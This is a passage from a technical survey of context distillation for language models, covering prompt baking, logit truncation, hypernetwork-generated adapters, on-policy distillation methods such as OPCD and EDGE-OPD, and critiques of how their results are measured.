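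Stopping the training early gives a weaker version of the prompt's effect, which Bhargava and colleagues call half-baking. They trained a model on an instruction to always be sad and scored its replies with an automatic sentiment tool. As training continued, negative sentiment rose smoothly from the unprompted model's level to the prompted model's. A half-trained model consistently wrote moderately sad replies, whereas averaging the prompted and unprompted models' probabilities would probably give a mixture of neutral and very sad ones. Half-baking worked less well for facts, sometimes causing the model to make up related information.

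### How close the baked models came

The experiments, from 2024, used Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The main one covered six benchmarks: maths word problems (GSM8K and ASDiv), short Python programs (MBPP), school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). The context was a few-shot prompt, a handful of worked examples with the reasoning written out. On every benchmark, the baked model without the examples scored within 1.4 percentage points of the original model with them, averaged over three training runs.

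That is a good result, but a small gap is stronger evidence of faithful copying on some benchmarks than on others. On ASDiv, the worked examples changed the original model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a student that had learned nothing would also have come within 1.4 points of the prompted model. Two models can also have similar accuracy but get different questions wrong.

For instructions such as "always sad" or "reply with the user's words in reverse order", the baked models performed within 8% of the prompted model on questions held out from training. Bhargava and colleagues also tested baked models on unrelated benchmarks, in long dialogues and with the prompt added back.

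They also compared the baked and prompted models' probabilities directly. They computed each model's log-likelihoods for responses to unseen questions and measured how well the two sets agreed. The main text reports that $r^2$ rose from −16.24 before baking to 0.96 after it, but the figure caption reports a rise from 0.69 to 0.98. These may be different statistics under one name, since a coefficient of determination can be negative but a squared correlation cannot. Both final values indicate close agreement, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

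In the last test, Bhargava and colleagues checked whether baking can add knowledge. They used two news items from August 2024, after the model's training data ended. The first was the arrest in France of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, and the second was his release on bail. They wrote 20 questions about the events, including some with false premises, such as whether France had arrested Elon Musk. To combine the two items, they baked the first into the model and then baked the second into the resulting model.

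| News item supplied | In the prompt | Baked in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Arrest and charges | 65% | 55% |
| Release on bail | 70% | 57.5% |
| Both | 80% | 77.5% |

Baking therefore recovered 81% to 97% of what the prompt added. But each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so the three gaps between baking and prompting are between half a question and two and a half questions. The test supports the claim that baking can add a fact to a model, but it is too small to rank baking against prompting or to show that two facts transfer better than one. Bhargava and colleagues also observed that when two prompts contradict each other, the order in which they are baked in matters. Baking in that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race and then that he was dropping out produced a different model from baking in the same prompts in the opposite order.

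### How many probabilities does the student need?

Bhargava and colleagues varied how many of the teacher's most probable tokens entered the loss, using an instruction to reverse the user's words. They report that, for a given dataset size, the student generalised only when the loss included more than a critical number of logits, and they suspect that a larger dataset would lower this number. This fits the argument about noise above. However, they tested only one task, the text gives no figure for the threshold, and the plot has the caption of a different experiment. The result is reasonable evidence that one token per position can be too few on a small dataset, but it doesn't show how to choose the number.

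Using full distributions can take a lot of memory or storage. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) notes that running the teacher alongside the student during training requires memory for both models and for two full-vocabulary arrays at each position. If the developer runs the teacher beforehand, its probabilities have to be stored. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, estimate that storing every probability for a trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes, or 128 kilobytes per token. The developer can save space by storing only the teacher's $k$ largest probabilities at each position, which is known as top-k truncation.

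Context distillation usually involves much less data than that. If the shop trained on 3,000 replies of 100 tokens each, the full distributions would take about 38 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training an adapter also reduces the memory needed to run the teacher during training, because the teacher and student can share one copy of the original weights.

At each position, Askell and colleagues stored the prompted model's 50 highest log-probabilities and the indices of those tokens. They combined the probability of all other tokens into one extra category, so the student's loss was a KL divergence over 51 categories.

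The extra category makes a large difference. Suppose the shop's developer keeps only "Thanks" and "Hello", at 0.49 each, and leaves "Yo" out of the loss. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient for a student logit then becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in K} p_T(j)\Big)\,p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

where $K$ is the set of kept tokens and the last term is zero for the others. This reaches zero when the student gives "Thanks" and "Hello" 0.5 each and "Yo" nothing. So the student becomes overconfident in the kept tokens and learns never to use the rest. If the developer keeps only the single most probable token, the gradient is that of ordinary fine-tuning on that token, multiplied by the teacher's probability for it, as a derivation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) confirms. This is close to training on greedy output, with less weight on the positions where the teacher was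 unsure.

With the extra category, the kept tokens get the same gradient as under the full distribution, and the student learns the right total probability for the rest, but not how to divide it among them. Suppose the shop's rule about the product recall raises the probability of "recall" at some position from 0.00001 to 0.001. If the word stays outside the top 50, this hundredfold increase is counted only in the total, and the loss doesn't train the student to copy it. That matters little for one reply, but a faithful copy should also include rare responses to rare questions.

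Anshumann and colleagues measured how much truncation degrades the student by training models with 300 million parameters on web text, with a teacher ten times larger. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Targets at each position | Loss on text (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actual next token, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
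| Teacher's top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Teacher's top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Teacher's top 50 and an extra category | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random from the teacher | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Teacher's full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Training on the top 12 tokens did worse than training with no teacher, while training on 12 tokens drawn at random did as well as training on the full distribution. The random method draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities and uses their frequencies as the target, much as Snell and colleagues did with 100 draws per position. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors go in different directions and largely cancel over many positions. Truncation produces errors in the same direction every time, so more data doesn't remove them. Consistent with this, on one batch the gradient from 12 random tokens was within 4 degrees of the full-distribution gradient,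 while the gradient from the top 300 was 30 degrees off.

Truncation seems to harm task scores much less than it harms the student's predicted probabilities. In *CSD* (2026), keeping 16, 128 or 8,192 of the teacher's probabilities gave average task scores within 0.59 points of using them all, and keeping 128 halved the time per training step. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping 128 raised the validation loss by 0.11 nats per token. Anshumann and colleagues found both effects in a student with 3 billion parameters. When it learned from the top 12 probabilities, it had a worse loss than a student trained without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37) but a better average on standard tasks (56.6 against 55.6). A developer who cares only about task scores can therefore truncate heavily. But good task scores don't show that the student copies the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who wants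 that needs to compare the probabilities directly.

These experiments trained students on general text from a larger teacher, so the figures may not carry over to context distillation, where the student and teacher start as the same model. The student's probabilities for unlikely tokens are then probably about right before training. This makes truncation with an extra category less risky than the table suggests, since it mostly keeps those tokens in the same proportions as in the unprompted model. Truncation without the extra category is still a bad idea because it pushes their probabilities towards zero.

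Truncation is now common. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of released models that learned from the teacher's top 32 logits, with a separate loss term for the relative probabilities among those 32. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's most probable tokens instead, which suits reverse KL, and its loss again includes an extra category for all other tokens.

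### Predicting the weight change in one pass

*Doc-to-LoRA* avoids a separate training run for each context by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. The hypernetwork reads a context and produces an adapter for a frozen language model in a single pass.

The language model reads the context, and the hypernetwork takes the model's activations at each layer as input. An attention mechanism compresses these activations into a fixed number of vectors, regardless of the context's length. Each vector then becomes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$. For long documents, the hypernetwork processes the text in chunks and joins the resulting adapters, so the rank of the combined adapter grows with the document's length.

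The training loss is the context distillation loss, averaged over many contexts. Gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork, rather than one adapter for one context, so that the adapters it produces make the model answer as if the context were in its prompt. The training set had about 3.2 million passages, mostly educational web pages. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web page, and the language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answered each one with the passage in its prompt. The researchers stored the top 16 logits for every token of these answers.

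They then compared the hypernetwork with ordinary context distillation on 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer, relative to the same model's score with the passage in its prompt.

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 8.8 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 s |
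| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 s |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 0.601 | 312 s |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 s |

The top row is an upper bound, since nobody knows the user's question in advance. It also indicates that a rank-8 adapter can hold what a given question requires. Ordinary distillation fell short mainly because it trained on too few questions, and its score was still rising at 100. The researchers concede that it would probably outperform the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands. The comparison therefore favors the hypernetwork only when a model has to absorb a new document quickly, within a second or even ten minutes.

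Even under limited budgets, the hypernetwork's advantage over distillation varied. On a larger SQuAD sample, the hypernetwork scored 0.814 and distillation on 20 questions scored 0.689, a much smaller gap than in the table. With longer documents and 25 questions, the hypernetwork scored higher on two benchmarks (0.857 against 0.745, and 0.534 against 0.480) and lower on the third (0.481 against 0.528). The times also exclude training the hypernetwork, which took 100,000 steps on eight GPUs. That training is worthwhile for someone with a stream of new documents, but much less so for an operator with one system prompt.

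*Doc-to-LoRA* tested the value of the teacher's probabilities by training a second hypernetwork with ordinary next-token prediction instead of KL. Halfway through training, the KL version scored 0.819 on SQuAD and the other scored 0.763. A harder test reversed the training arrangement, so that the hypernetwork read the question and the language model saw only the passage. The answers then covered 38.5% of the reference words with KL and 23.5% with next-token prediction. The researchers attribute the difference to the teacher's probabilities carrying its uncertainty and alternative answers as well as its chosen one. The comparison used unfinished models, but it suggests that even 16 probabilities per token can be worth storing.

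The hypernetwork's adapters lowered the model's score when the question was unrelated to the context. The researchers gave the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant." instead of the passage and then asked the SQuAD questions. The unmodified model with that sentence in its prompt scored 0.201, ordinary distillation 0.211 and the hypernetwork 0.096. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the context, because every question in its training data was. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this. The flaw is serious when the context is a system prompt, because an assistant has to answer many questions unrelated to its system prompt.

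*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that hypernetwork-generated adapters for different documents resembled one another and concentrated their effect in a few directions, while adapters fine-tuned directly on different documents were nearly unrelated. Hypernetworks thus seem to change the model's weights differently from direct fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned adapters were trained on next-token prediction and question answering, so the result does not settle how distilled adapters would compare. Later designs keep the same basic loss but may generate adapters differently. For example, the hypernetwork in *Encode Once, Answer Many* generates the adapter for all layers together, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately.

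### Access, vocabulary and prefixes

This method requires the teacher's probabilities. This is often not a problem in context distillation, because someone who can train the student's weights can usually also run the same model as the teacher. It is a problem when the teacher is a stronger model available only through a commercial service, or when the developer fine-tunes through a service that accepts only text.

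The two models also need the same vocabulary, since KL compares their probabilities token by token. This is always the case when a model learns from a prompted copy of itself. Distilling between model families requires special methods, such as the one in *CSD*, which transfers from a Qwen model to a Llama model.

Like fine-tuning on text, Prompt Baking and Doc-to-LoRA train only on the teacher's prefixes, so they give the student little training in how to continue after its own mistakes. Suppose the shop's student quotes a return period of 13 days where the teacher would almost always have written 30. The training data contain the teacher's exact probabilities for what follows "30" but almost none for what follows "13".

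## Correcting the student on its own responses

On-policy distillation has the student write the training responses itself, so the prompted teacher also scores what the student writes after its own mistakes.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on prefixes written by people or other models and having it continue its own. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes it as the result of training a student on the teacher's distribution but evaluating it on its own rollouts. If the student copied the teacher perfectly, its prefixes would look like the teacher's and there would be no bias. But an imperfect student will sooner or later write something the teacher would not, and must then continue from it.

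Small errors add up over a response. If the student has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would practically never write, only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of its 200-token replies would contain no such token. Many of these slips are harmless, but *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that errors can accumulate from step to step in a chain of reasoning.

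On-policy training removes this mismatch but creates another, because the teacher must judge text it would not have written. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-dimensional navigation task in which the teacher and the untrained student head for different targets. When their directions were 30 or 45 degrees apart, the student learned to reach the teacher's target. At 60 degrees or more, the later parts of the student's path were more likely to enter regions where the teacher's feedback was unreliable. Training stayed stable when it used only the feedback at each position, but also passing later feedback back to earlier positions spread the noise.

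Agents can have the same problem, since their actions may lead to situations where the teacher cannot supervise reliably. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) mentions one remedy, in which the student chooses its actions from recorded teacher histories. The problem is usually milder in context distillation because the teacher and student normally start as the same model.

### How On-Policy Context Distillation works

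In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, researchers at Microsoft described a method they call OPCD. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs $x$.
2. Have the student write a complete response to each input without the context.
3. Give the teacher the context, the input and the student's response, and compute its probabilities at every position.
4. At each position, compute the reverse KL over the 256 tokens that the student considers most probable.
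5. Average over the positions and responses, and update the student's weights.

The updated student then generates new responses for the next batch. This method corresponds to the general objective for context distillation with $\rho$ set to the current student and $D$ set to the reverse KL.

The teacher doesn't generate any text, so it needs only one pass over each response. Generating the student's responses takes the most compute, and a developer can't do it in advance because the responses have to come from the current student. A run of 50 steps with 128 inputs each uses 6,400 responses. Leaving out tokens beyond the top 256 usually changes the loss little, because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability for it.

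At a given prefix, the gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is

$$p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right]$$

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the shop's student is about to state the return period and gives "30" a probability of 0.7 and "13" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The KL is 1.46 nats. The gradient is +1.27 for "13" and −1.27 for "30", so training pushes the student firmly towards "30".

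Off-policy training can make that correction too, because the teacher could have written everything before the number. On-policy training helps with what comes after it. Once the student has drawn "13", its response continues from there, and the student learns what the prompted teacher would write next, which might be a correction of the figure.

### Results against off-policy distillation

The researchers tested OPCD with two kinds of context. The first was a list of lessons that a model had drawn from its own attempts at a task. For maths, Qwen3-8B solved 30 problems and wrote general advice after each one, without being told whether its solution was correct. One lesson was that a number is congruent to the sum of its digits modulo 9. Other models did the same for two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to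 a target on a 6-by-6 grid. The game descriptions left out some of the rules, so the models had to infer them.

The other kind of context was a system prompt. There were two, one for medical multiple-choice questions and one for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful. In every row below, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student from before this training, with the context in its prompt. The off-policy baseline trained the student on the teacher's responses with forward KL. "Random lessons" rows average the results for three contexts drawn from a pool of 300, and "best lessons" rows use the context that scored highest on validation problems.

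| Task and model | No context | Context in prompt | Off-policy student | OPCD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random lessons, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Maths, best lessons, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, random lessons, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Frozen Lake, best lessons, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, best lessons, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
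| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

OPCD beat the off-policy baseline in ten of the eleven rows. The off-policy student led only with the safety prompt on Llama-3.2-3B, by 0.2 points, or one question in 500. Most of OPCD's leads are also small. In Sokoban it won three more games out of 128 than the baseline, and on maths with the best lessons it solved 14 more problems out of 1,000. In Frozen Lake with random lessons, its lead of 3.6 points is smaller than the 6.4-point spread among its own results. OPCD's lead in ten rows is better evidence than the result in any single row, although several rows share a task or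 a model.

The safety questions have yes-or-no answers, so the unprompted Llama-3.2-3B's score of 30.7 is worse than guessing. The model probably lost many points by not answering in the required format, which the safety prompt specifies. If so, much of the rise to 83 came from learning the format, which either training method can teach.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B using Qwen3-8B, with its lessons in the prompt, as the teacher. Both smaller models improved, whereas putting the same lessons in their own prompts could make them worse. A context can therefore help a student through a larger teacher even when the student cannot use it directly.

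### Does the student really beat its teacher?

In all eleven rows, OPCD and the off-policy baseline both scored higher than the prompted model they were copying. The researchers suggest that the student benefits from training on questions that the original model had not seen. The scores may also be higher because of how the researchers chose which version of the student to report. They saved a version every two steps, or 25 over a run of 50 steps. For the maths and game tasks they reported the version with the highest test accuracy, and for the system prompts they averaged the three best.

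Picking the best of 25 noisy scores inflates the result. With 128 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points. If the 25 scores varied independently by that much, the best would be almost nine points above their average. Successive versions of one model play the same games and make similar moves, so the real inflation is probably much smaller. The inflation still favours the student over the prompted model, which had only one version to report. It matters less when comparing OPCD with the off-policy baseline, assuming the researchers selected both results the same way.

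Wang, Chen and colleagues (*When Context Returns*, 2026) reported less favorable results. They built on the OPCD code but averaged the last three checkpoints saved at regular intervals, regardless of score. The table covers the twelve settings where the student and teacher started as the same model.

| Task and model | No context | Context in prompt | OPCD student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
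| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 |
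| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 |

The student scored below the prompted model in ten of the twelve settings. In three of them, training left it scoring below even the original model without any context. In two of those three, both with Qwen3-8B, the prompt had raised accuracy by less than a point, so the student had little to gain.

Besides choosing checkpoints differently from the Microsoft paper, Wang and colleagues trained for up to 100 steps and optimised a separate system prompt for each model. On the medical questions, the Llama-3.1-8B student reached nearly the same accuracy in both papers, 76.7 and 77.1. The student beat the prompted model in the Microsoft paper, where the prompted model scored 72.2, but not in the later paper, where a better prompt raised that score to 79.2. The claim that distillation surpasses prompting may therefore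 depend partly on a weak prompt. Wang and colleagues ran each setting once and included no off-policy baseline, so their results don't show which training method is better. They also measured harm rates when the context was put back.

Another weakness of the comparison between OPCD and its baseline is that it changes both whether the student or the teacher writes the responses and the direction of the KL. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) also treats these as separate choices.

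Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, used forward KL throughout, so their two training methods differed only in who wrote the responses. A 1.7-billion-parameter student learned to translate logic puzzles from English into formulas, and a solver used them to determine whether each puzzle's conclusion was true, false or unknown. On-policy training scored higher in eleven of twelve comparisons, and its average lead across all twelve was 2.4 percentage points. The exception was on the ProverQA dataset with a 4-billion-parameter teacher that saw the correct formulas, where off-policy training scored 68.4 and on-policy training 66.0. These results support using student-written responses, though the teachers were larger than the student and had no additional context in half the comparisons.

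### Frozen and moving teachers

A developer can keep the teacher frozen at its original weights or let it change along with the student. A moving teacher has the same weights as the student, and only the prompt differs. The Microsoft researchers found that the frozen teacher worked much better. In Sokoban, the student won 53.9% of games with a frozen teacher and 18.8% with a moving one. On the medical questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.8 with a frozen teacher and 50.0 with a moving one. The researchers also report that training with a moving teacher sometimes diverged after a while, which they attribute to the variance that a changing teacher adds to the learning signal.

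OPCD's loss also gives a reason to expect trouble when the teacher's weights change along with the student's. The loss depends on the weights through the model's behaviour without the context and, as Wang and colleagues point out, does not constrain the same model's behaviour with the context, which is the training target. An update meant for the student can therefore distort the teacher, and the next update will pull the student towards the distorted version.

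A common compromise is a teacher that follows the student slowly, using an exponential moving average of the student's weights:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow m\,\theta_T + (1-m)\,\theta_S$$

With $m = 0.99$, each step moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the student. The Microsoft researchers note that this can reduce the instability. But a frozen teacher is the natural choice for someone who wants a faithful copy, because the student should match the original model with its prompt.

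### Behaviours the student never produces

The main weakness of training a student on its own responses is that they may never contain the behaviour it is meant to learn. If the shop's student never mentions the product recall, the teacher has no sentence about it to score.

The teacher's probabilities at the position where that sentence should begin still carry the information, but training with reverse KL barely uses it. Suppose a student should learn to call itself EdgeRunner, but after "My name is" it gives "Edge" a probability of one in a million and its old name, "Nemotron", nearly all the rest. The prompted teacher gives "Edge" 0.9 and "Nemotron" 0.1. The reverse KL is large, at 2.3 nats, but the gradient for "Edge" is only −0.000016 because the formula multiplies by the student's probability for the token. A loss restricted to the student's top 256 tokens would probably leave "Edge"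 out entirely. Forward KL at the same prefix would give a gradient of −0.9, so the choice of loss matters here as well as who writes the response.

Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *EDGE-OPD*. The context was a paragraph telling the model that it was EdgeRunner AI, an assistant for military users, and that it should always identify itself by that name. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B served as both student and teacher. The loss was a reverse KL estimated from the sampled token alone, so tokens the student never sampled contributed nothing. After on-policy training, they removed the paragraph and asked the student 12 questions such as "Who are you?", five times each, and it never gave the new name.

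The solution was to guide some of the rollouts, half of them by default. In a guided rollout, the current student writes the response with the paragraph in its prompt, which makes the new name appear. The loss then scores the probabilities the student assigns to that response when the paragraph is not in the prompt.

The second part is an evidence mask, which selects the tokens to train on. For each token $y_t$ in the response, the teacher computes its probability with and without the context, and the evidence is

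$$e_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c,x,y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})$$

A mask limits the loss to tokens with positive evidence, meaning those the paragraph makes more likely. If the teacher gives "Edge" a probability of 0.9 with the paragraph and one in a million without it, the evidence is 13.7 nats. The mask is meant to teach the new name without teaching changes in length or style that the paragraph causes.

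| Training | Paragraph in system message | Paragraph in user message |
|---|---|---|
| No guided rollouts | 0% | – |
| Guided, all tokens | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Guided, evidence mask | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Guided, evidence mask and anchor | 52.1% | 56.2% |

The figures show how often the student named itself EdgeRunner AI, using the best saved version of each run. The anchor is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training failed without guided rollouts and partly succeeded with them. The mask did not raise the rate, and the highest figure comes from training on every token. With 60 answers per figure, the standard error is at least 6 percentage points, so the differences among the guided runs mean little. The table has no row for the teacher, which is the model with the paragraph in its prompt, so it does not show how far 67% falls short of the teacher's rate.

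The mask was more useful for finding which tokens carry the information. When Lazaridis and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive evidence, the student used the new name in half of its answers. It never used the name when they trained only on tokens with negative evidence, or only on tokens with evidence near zero.

The mask failed on maths, where the context was a worked solution to each training problem. About 90% of these solutions contained the final answer. On a set of competition problems, the masked student scored 39.2% at best, compared with 53.1% for the untrained model and 58.3% for a student trained on tokens with evidence near zero. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that on maths the tokens with high evidence often give away the answer or commit the response to it too early. Copying them doesn't help the student solve a new problem, whereas copying a name works for every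 question about that name.

Guided rollouts bring the method closer to the off-policy recipes, since the responses again come from a model that can see the context. Lazaridis and colleagues still count them as on-policy because the current student's weights produce them. Guiding one rollout in eight was enough for the student to learn the name. Guiding all of them didn't teach the name any better, and it lowered maths scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompted teacher's responses, the simplest recipe, would also put the name in the training data. The experiments don't include that baseline, so they provide no evidence that guided on-policy training is better for teaching a rare behaviour.

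### When the learning signal fades

On-policy training can also stall when the student does explore. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), using ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher is a different model with no additional context. They ran seven student-teacher pairs on programming and maths for 200 updates each. Two of the teachers were the student itself after further reinforcement learning, and the other five were larger models.

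With the two teachers derived from the student, the loss ended 96.2% below its starting value on average, and the student closed 71% to 77% of the accuracy gap to the teacher. With the larger teachers, the loss soon stopped falling and ended only 25.1% below its starting value on average, and the students closed 13% to 48% of the gap.

To look for the cause, Zhao and colleagues treated training as a continuous process with very small steps. The rate at which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes is then

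$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\|g\|^2}{2\mathcal{L}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient that training follows. It ignores how the update changes the student's prefixes, an omission that Tang and Munos criticised. The learning signal $\mu$ compares the squared size of this gradient with the remaining loss. $\alpha$ accounts for the change in prefixes, and is positive when that change lowers the loss and negative when it raises it. Training can therefore stall because the gradient is small or because the change in prefixes cancels the improvement.

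With the larger teachers, an estimate of $\mu$ fell roughly tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. The change in prefixes explained the stall less consistently. In the programming run, $1+\alpha$ was positive at 19 of 20 measurements, so the change in prefixes was not cancelling the progress. In two maths runs, $1+\alpha$ was positive at only 12 and 13 of 20, so the change may have slowed training there. Zhao and colleagues stress that their gradient estimate is noisy and that they have not established why the gradient weakens. The EdgeRunner example above, with a loss of 2.3 nats and a gradient of almost zero, shows that reverse KL can produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that rare tokens caused it in these runs.

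Some obvious fixes did not help. For one maths student, results were nearly the same when training matched the full vocabulary instead of the top 16 tokens, or drew eight responses per question instead of one. Two maths students that were fine-tuned on the teacher's responses before on-policy training ended at 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without the fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the loss keeps falling until only a small remainder is left if the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's. The weights of the two successful maths and programming teachers differed from the student's by 0.5% and 0.03%. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, but the proof applies to it only if a nearby set of weights would reproduce its behaviour without the prompt. The patching experiments with Gemma suggest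 that nearby weights can usually do this only approximately. A prompt that changes the model's behaviour slightly is therefore more promising than one that changes it a lot.

### The teacher's context sets the size of the correction

How much the teacher and student initially disagree depends on what the context contains. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts*, measured this on maths problems with two kinds of context, the full solution and a skill card, which names a relevant principle, explains when it applies and lists common mistakes. A judge model could recover the answer from the question and the card 5.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% from the question and the full solution.

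The 99th percentile of the per-token KL was 13.0 nats with the full solution and 0.6 nats with the skill card. If the teacher is certain of a token, a forward KL of 13 nats means the student gives it a probability of about two in a million, while 0.6 nats means a probability of 55%. A teacher given the solution therefore sometimes favors tokens that the student would almost never choose. Jiang and colleagues caution that the measurement does not show that such tokens are impossible to learn, or that they account for the difference in the students' final scores.

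Their method, SKALD, combines on-policy distillation with a reward for correct answers. It reduces the largest corrections by changing the target from the teacher's distribution to

$$r(v) \propto p_T(v)\,p_S(v)^{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ starts at 0.8 and falls to zero over the first 80% of training. In the EdgeRunner example, a $\tau$ of 0.8 would lower the target for "Edge" from 90% to about 0.014%. As $\tau$ falls, the target returns to the teacher's distribution. Without this adjustment, training diverged in five of six runs across two model sizes, and with it every run converged. But the adjustment suppresses exactly the corrections that a rare behaviour needs, so it suits skills better than names or unusual facts.

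The skill cards had a modest effect on the final scores. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, replacing the full solution with a card raised average accuracy from 48.5% to 49.1%. Adjusting the target brought it to 49.9%, and distilling only on problems where the card had helped the untrained model brought it to 50.4%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 45.5%. When Jiang and colleagues removed the teacher's card but kept the rest of the method, accuracy was 48.0%, so the card accounts for about half of the gain over reinforcement learning. Giving the teacher cards from other problems yielded 48.8%, which suggests that some of the card's contribution did not depend on the relevant skill.

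Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison of contexts in their logic experiments. They gave the teacher either the correct formulas for each puzzle or one of five short instructions that applied to every puzzle, such as to use one fixed name for each concept. Their stricter score, pass⁴, is the chance that four attempts at the same puzzle are all correct. The table shows how each context changed pass⁴ relative to a teacher with no context, averaged over their on-policy experiments with Qwen models.

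| Test puzzles | Correct formulas | Average instruction |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| From another dataset | −7.8 | +0.7 |

The correct formulas helped more on puzzles like those in training but made the student worse on other datasets. The paper emphasises the best instruction for each dataset, which matched or beat the formulas on two of the three training datasets. That comparison favours the instructions, because the best one was picked from five. But even the average instruction transferred better than the formulas in 11 of 12 cases. Telling the teacher only whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown had almost no effect when the student answered the puzzles directly.

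It is less clear why particular instructions work. On one dataset, the untrained student's most frequent mistake was leaving out the symbol for "every". An instruction about that symbol reduced the mistake and gave the largest gain. But on ProverQA, the best instruction was about naming concepts consistently, although only 2.8% of the student's attempts contained inconsistent names. Accuracy rose after training even though that mistake became slightly more common, so the instruction must have helped in some way other than the intended one.

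A context that changes from one input to the next also limits how well any student can do. If the input does not reveal what the context contains, the student has to average over the possibilities. With forward KL, the loss that remains for the best possible student at each position is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y_t;\,C \mid X,\,Y_{<t})$$

which measures how much the context reveals about the next token beyond what the input and the response so far already reveal. For a single fixed system prompt this quantity is zero, because there is nothing for the student to guess. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, most of which used one fixed context per task. Their students still scored below the prompted model in most settings, so missing information cannot explain that gap.

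## How the remaining difference is measured

A distilled student can do a task well without doing what the prompted teacher would do. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish generalization, which is how well the student predicts on new data similar to its training data, from fidelity, which is how well it matches the teacher's predictions. Papers on context distillation often draw conclusions about fidelity while reporting only test scores, which measure generalization.

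Suppose the shop has 100 test questions with known answers, and the teacher and the student each get 80 right. The number of questions that only one of them gets right can be anywhere from 0, if they miss the same 20, to 40, if they have no misses in common. It would be about 32 if their mistakes were independent. They can also give different wrong answers to the same question, which a task score doesn't show either.

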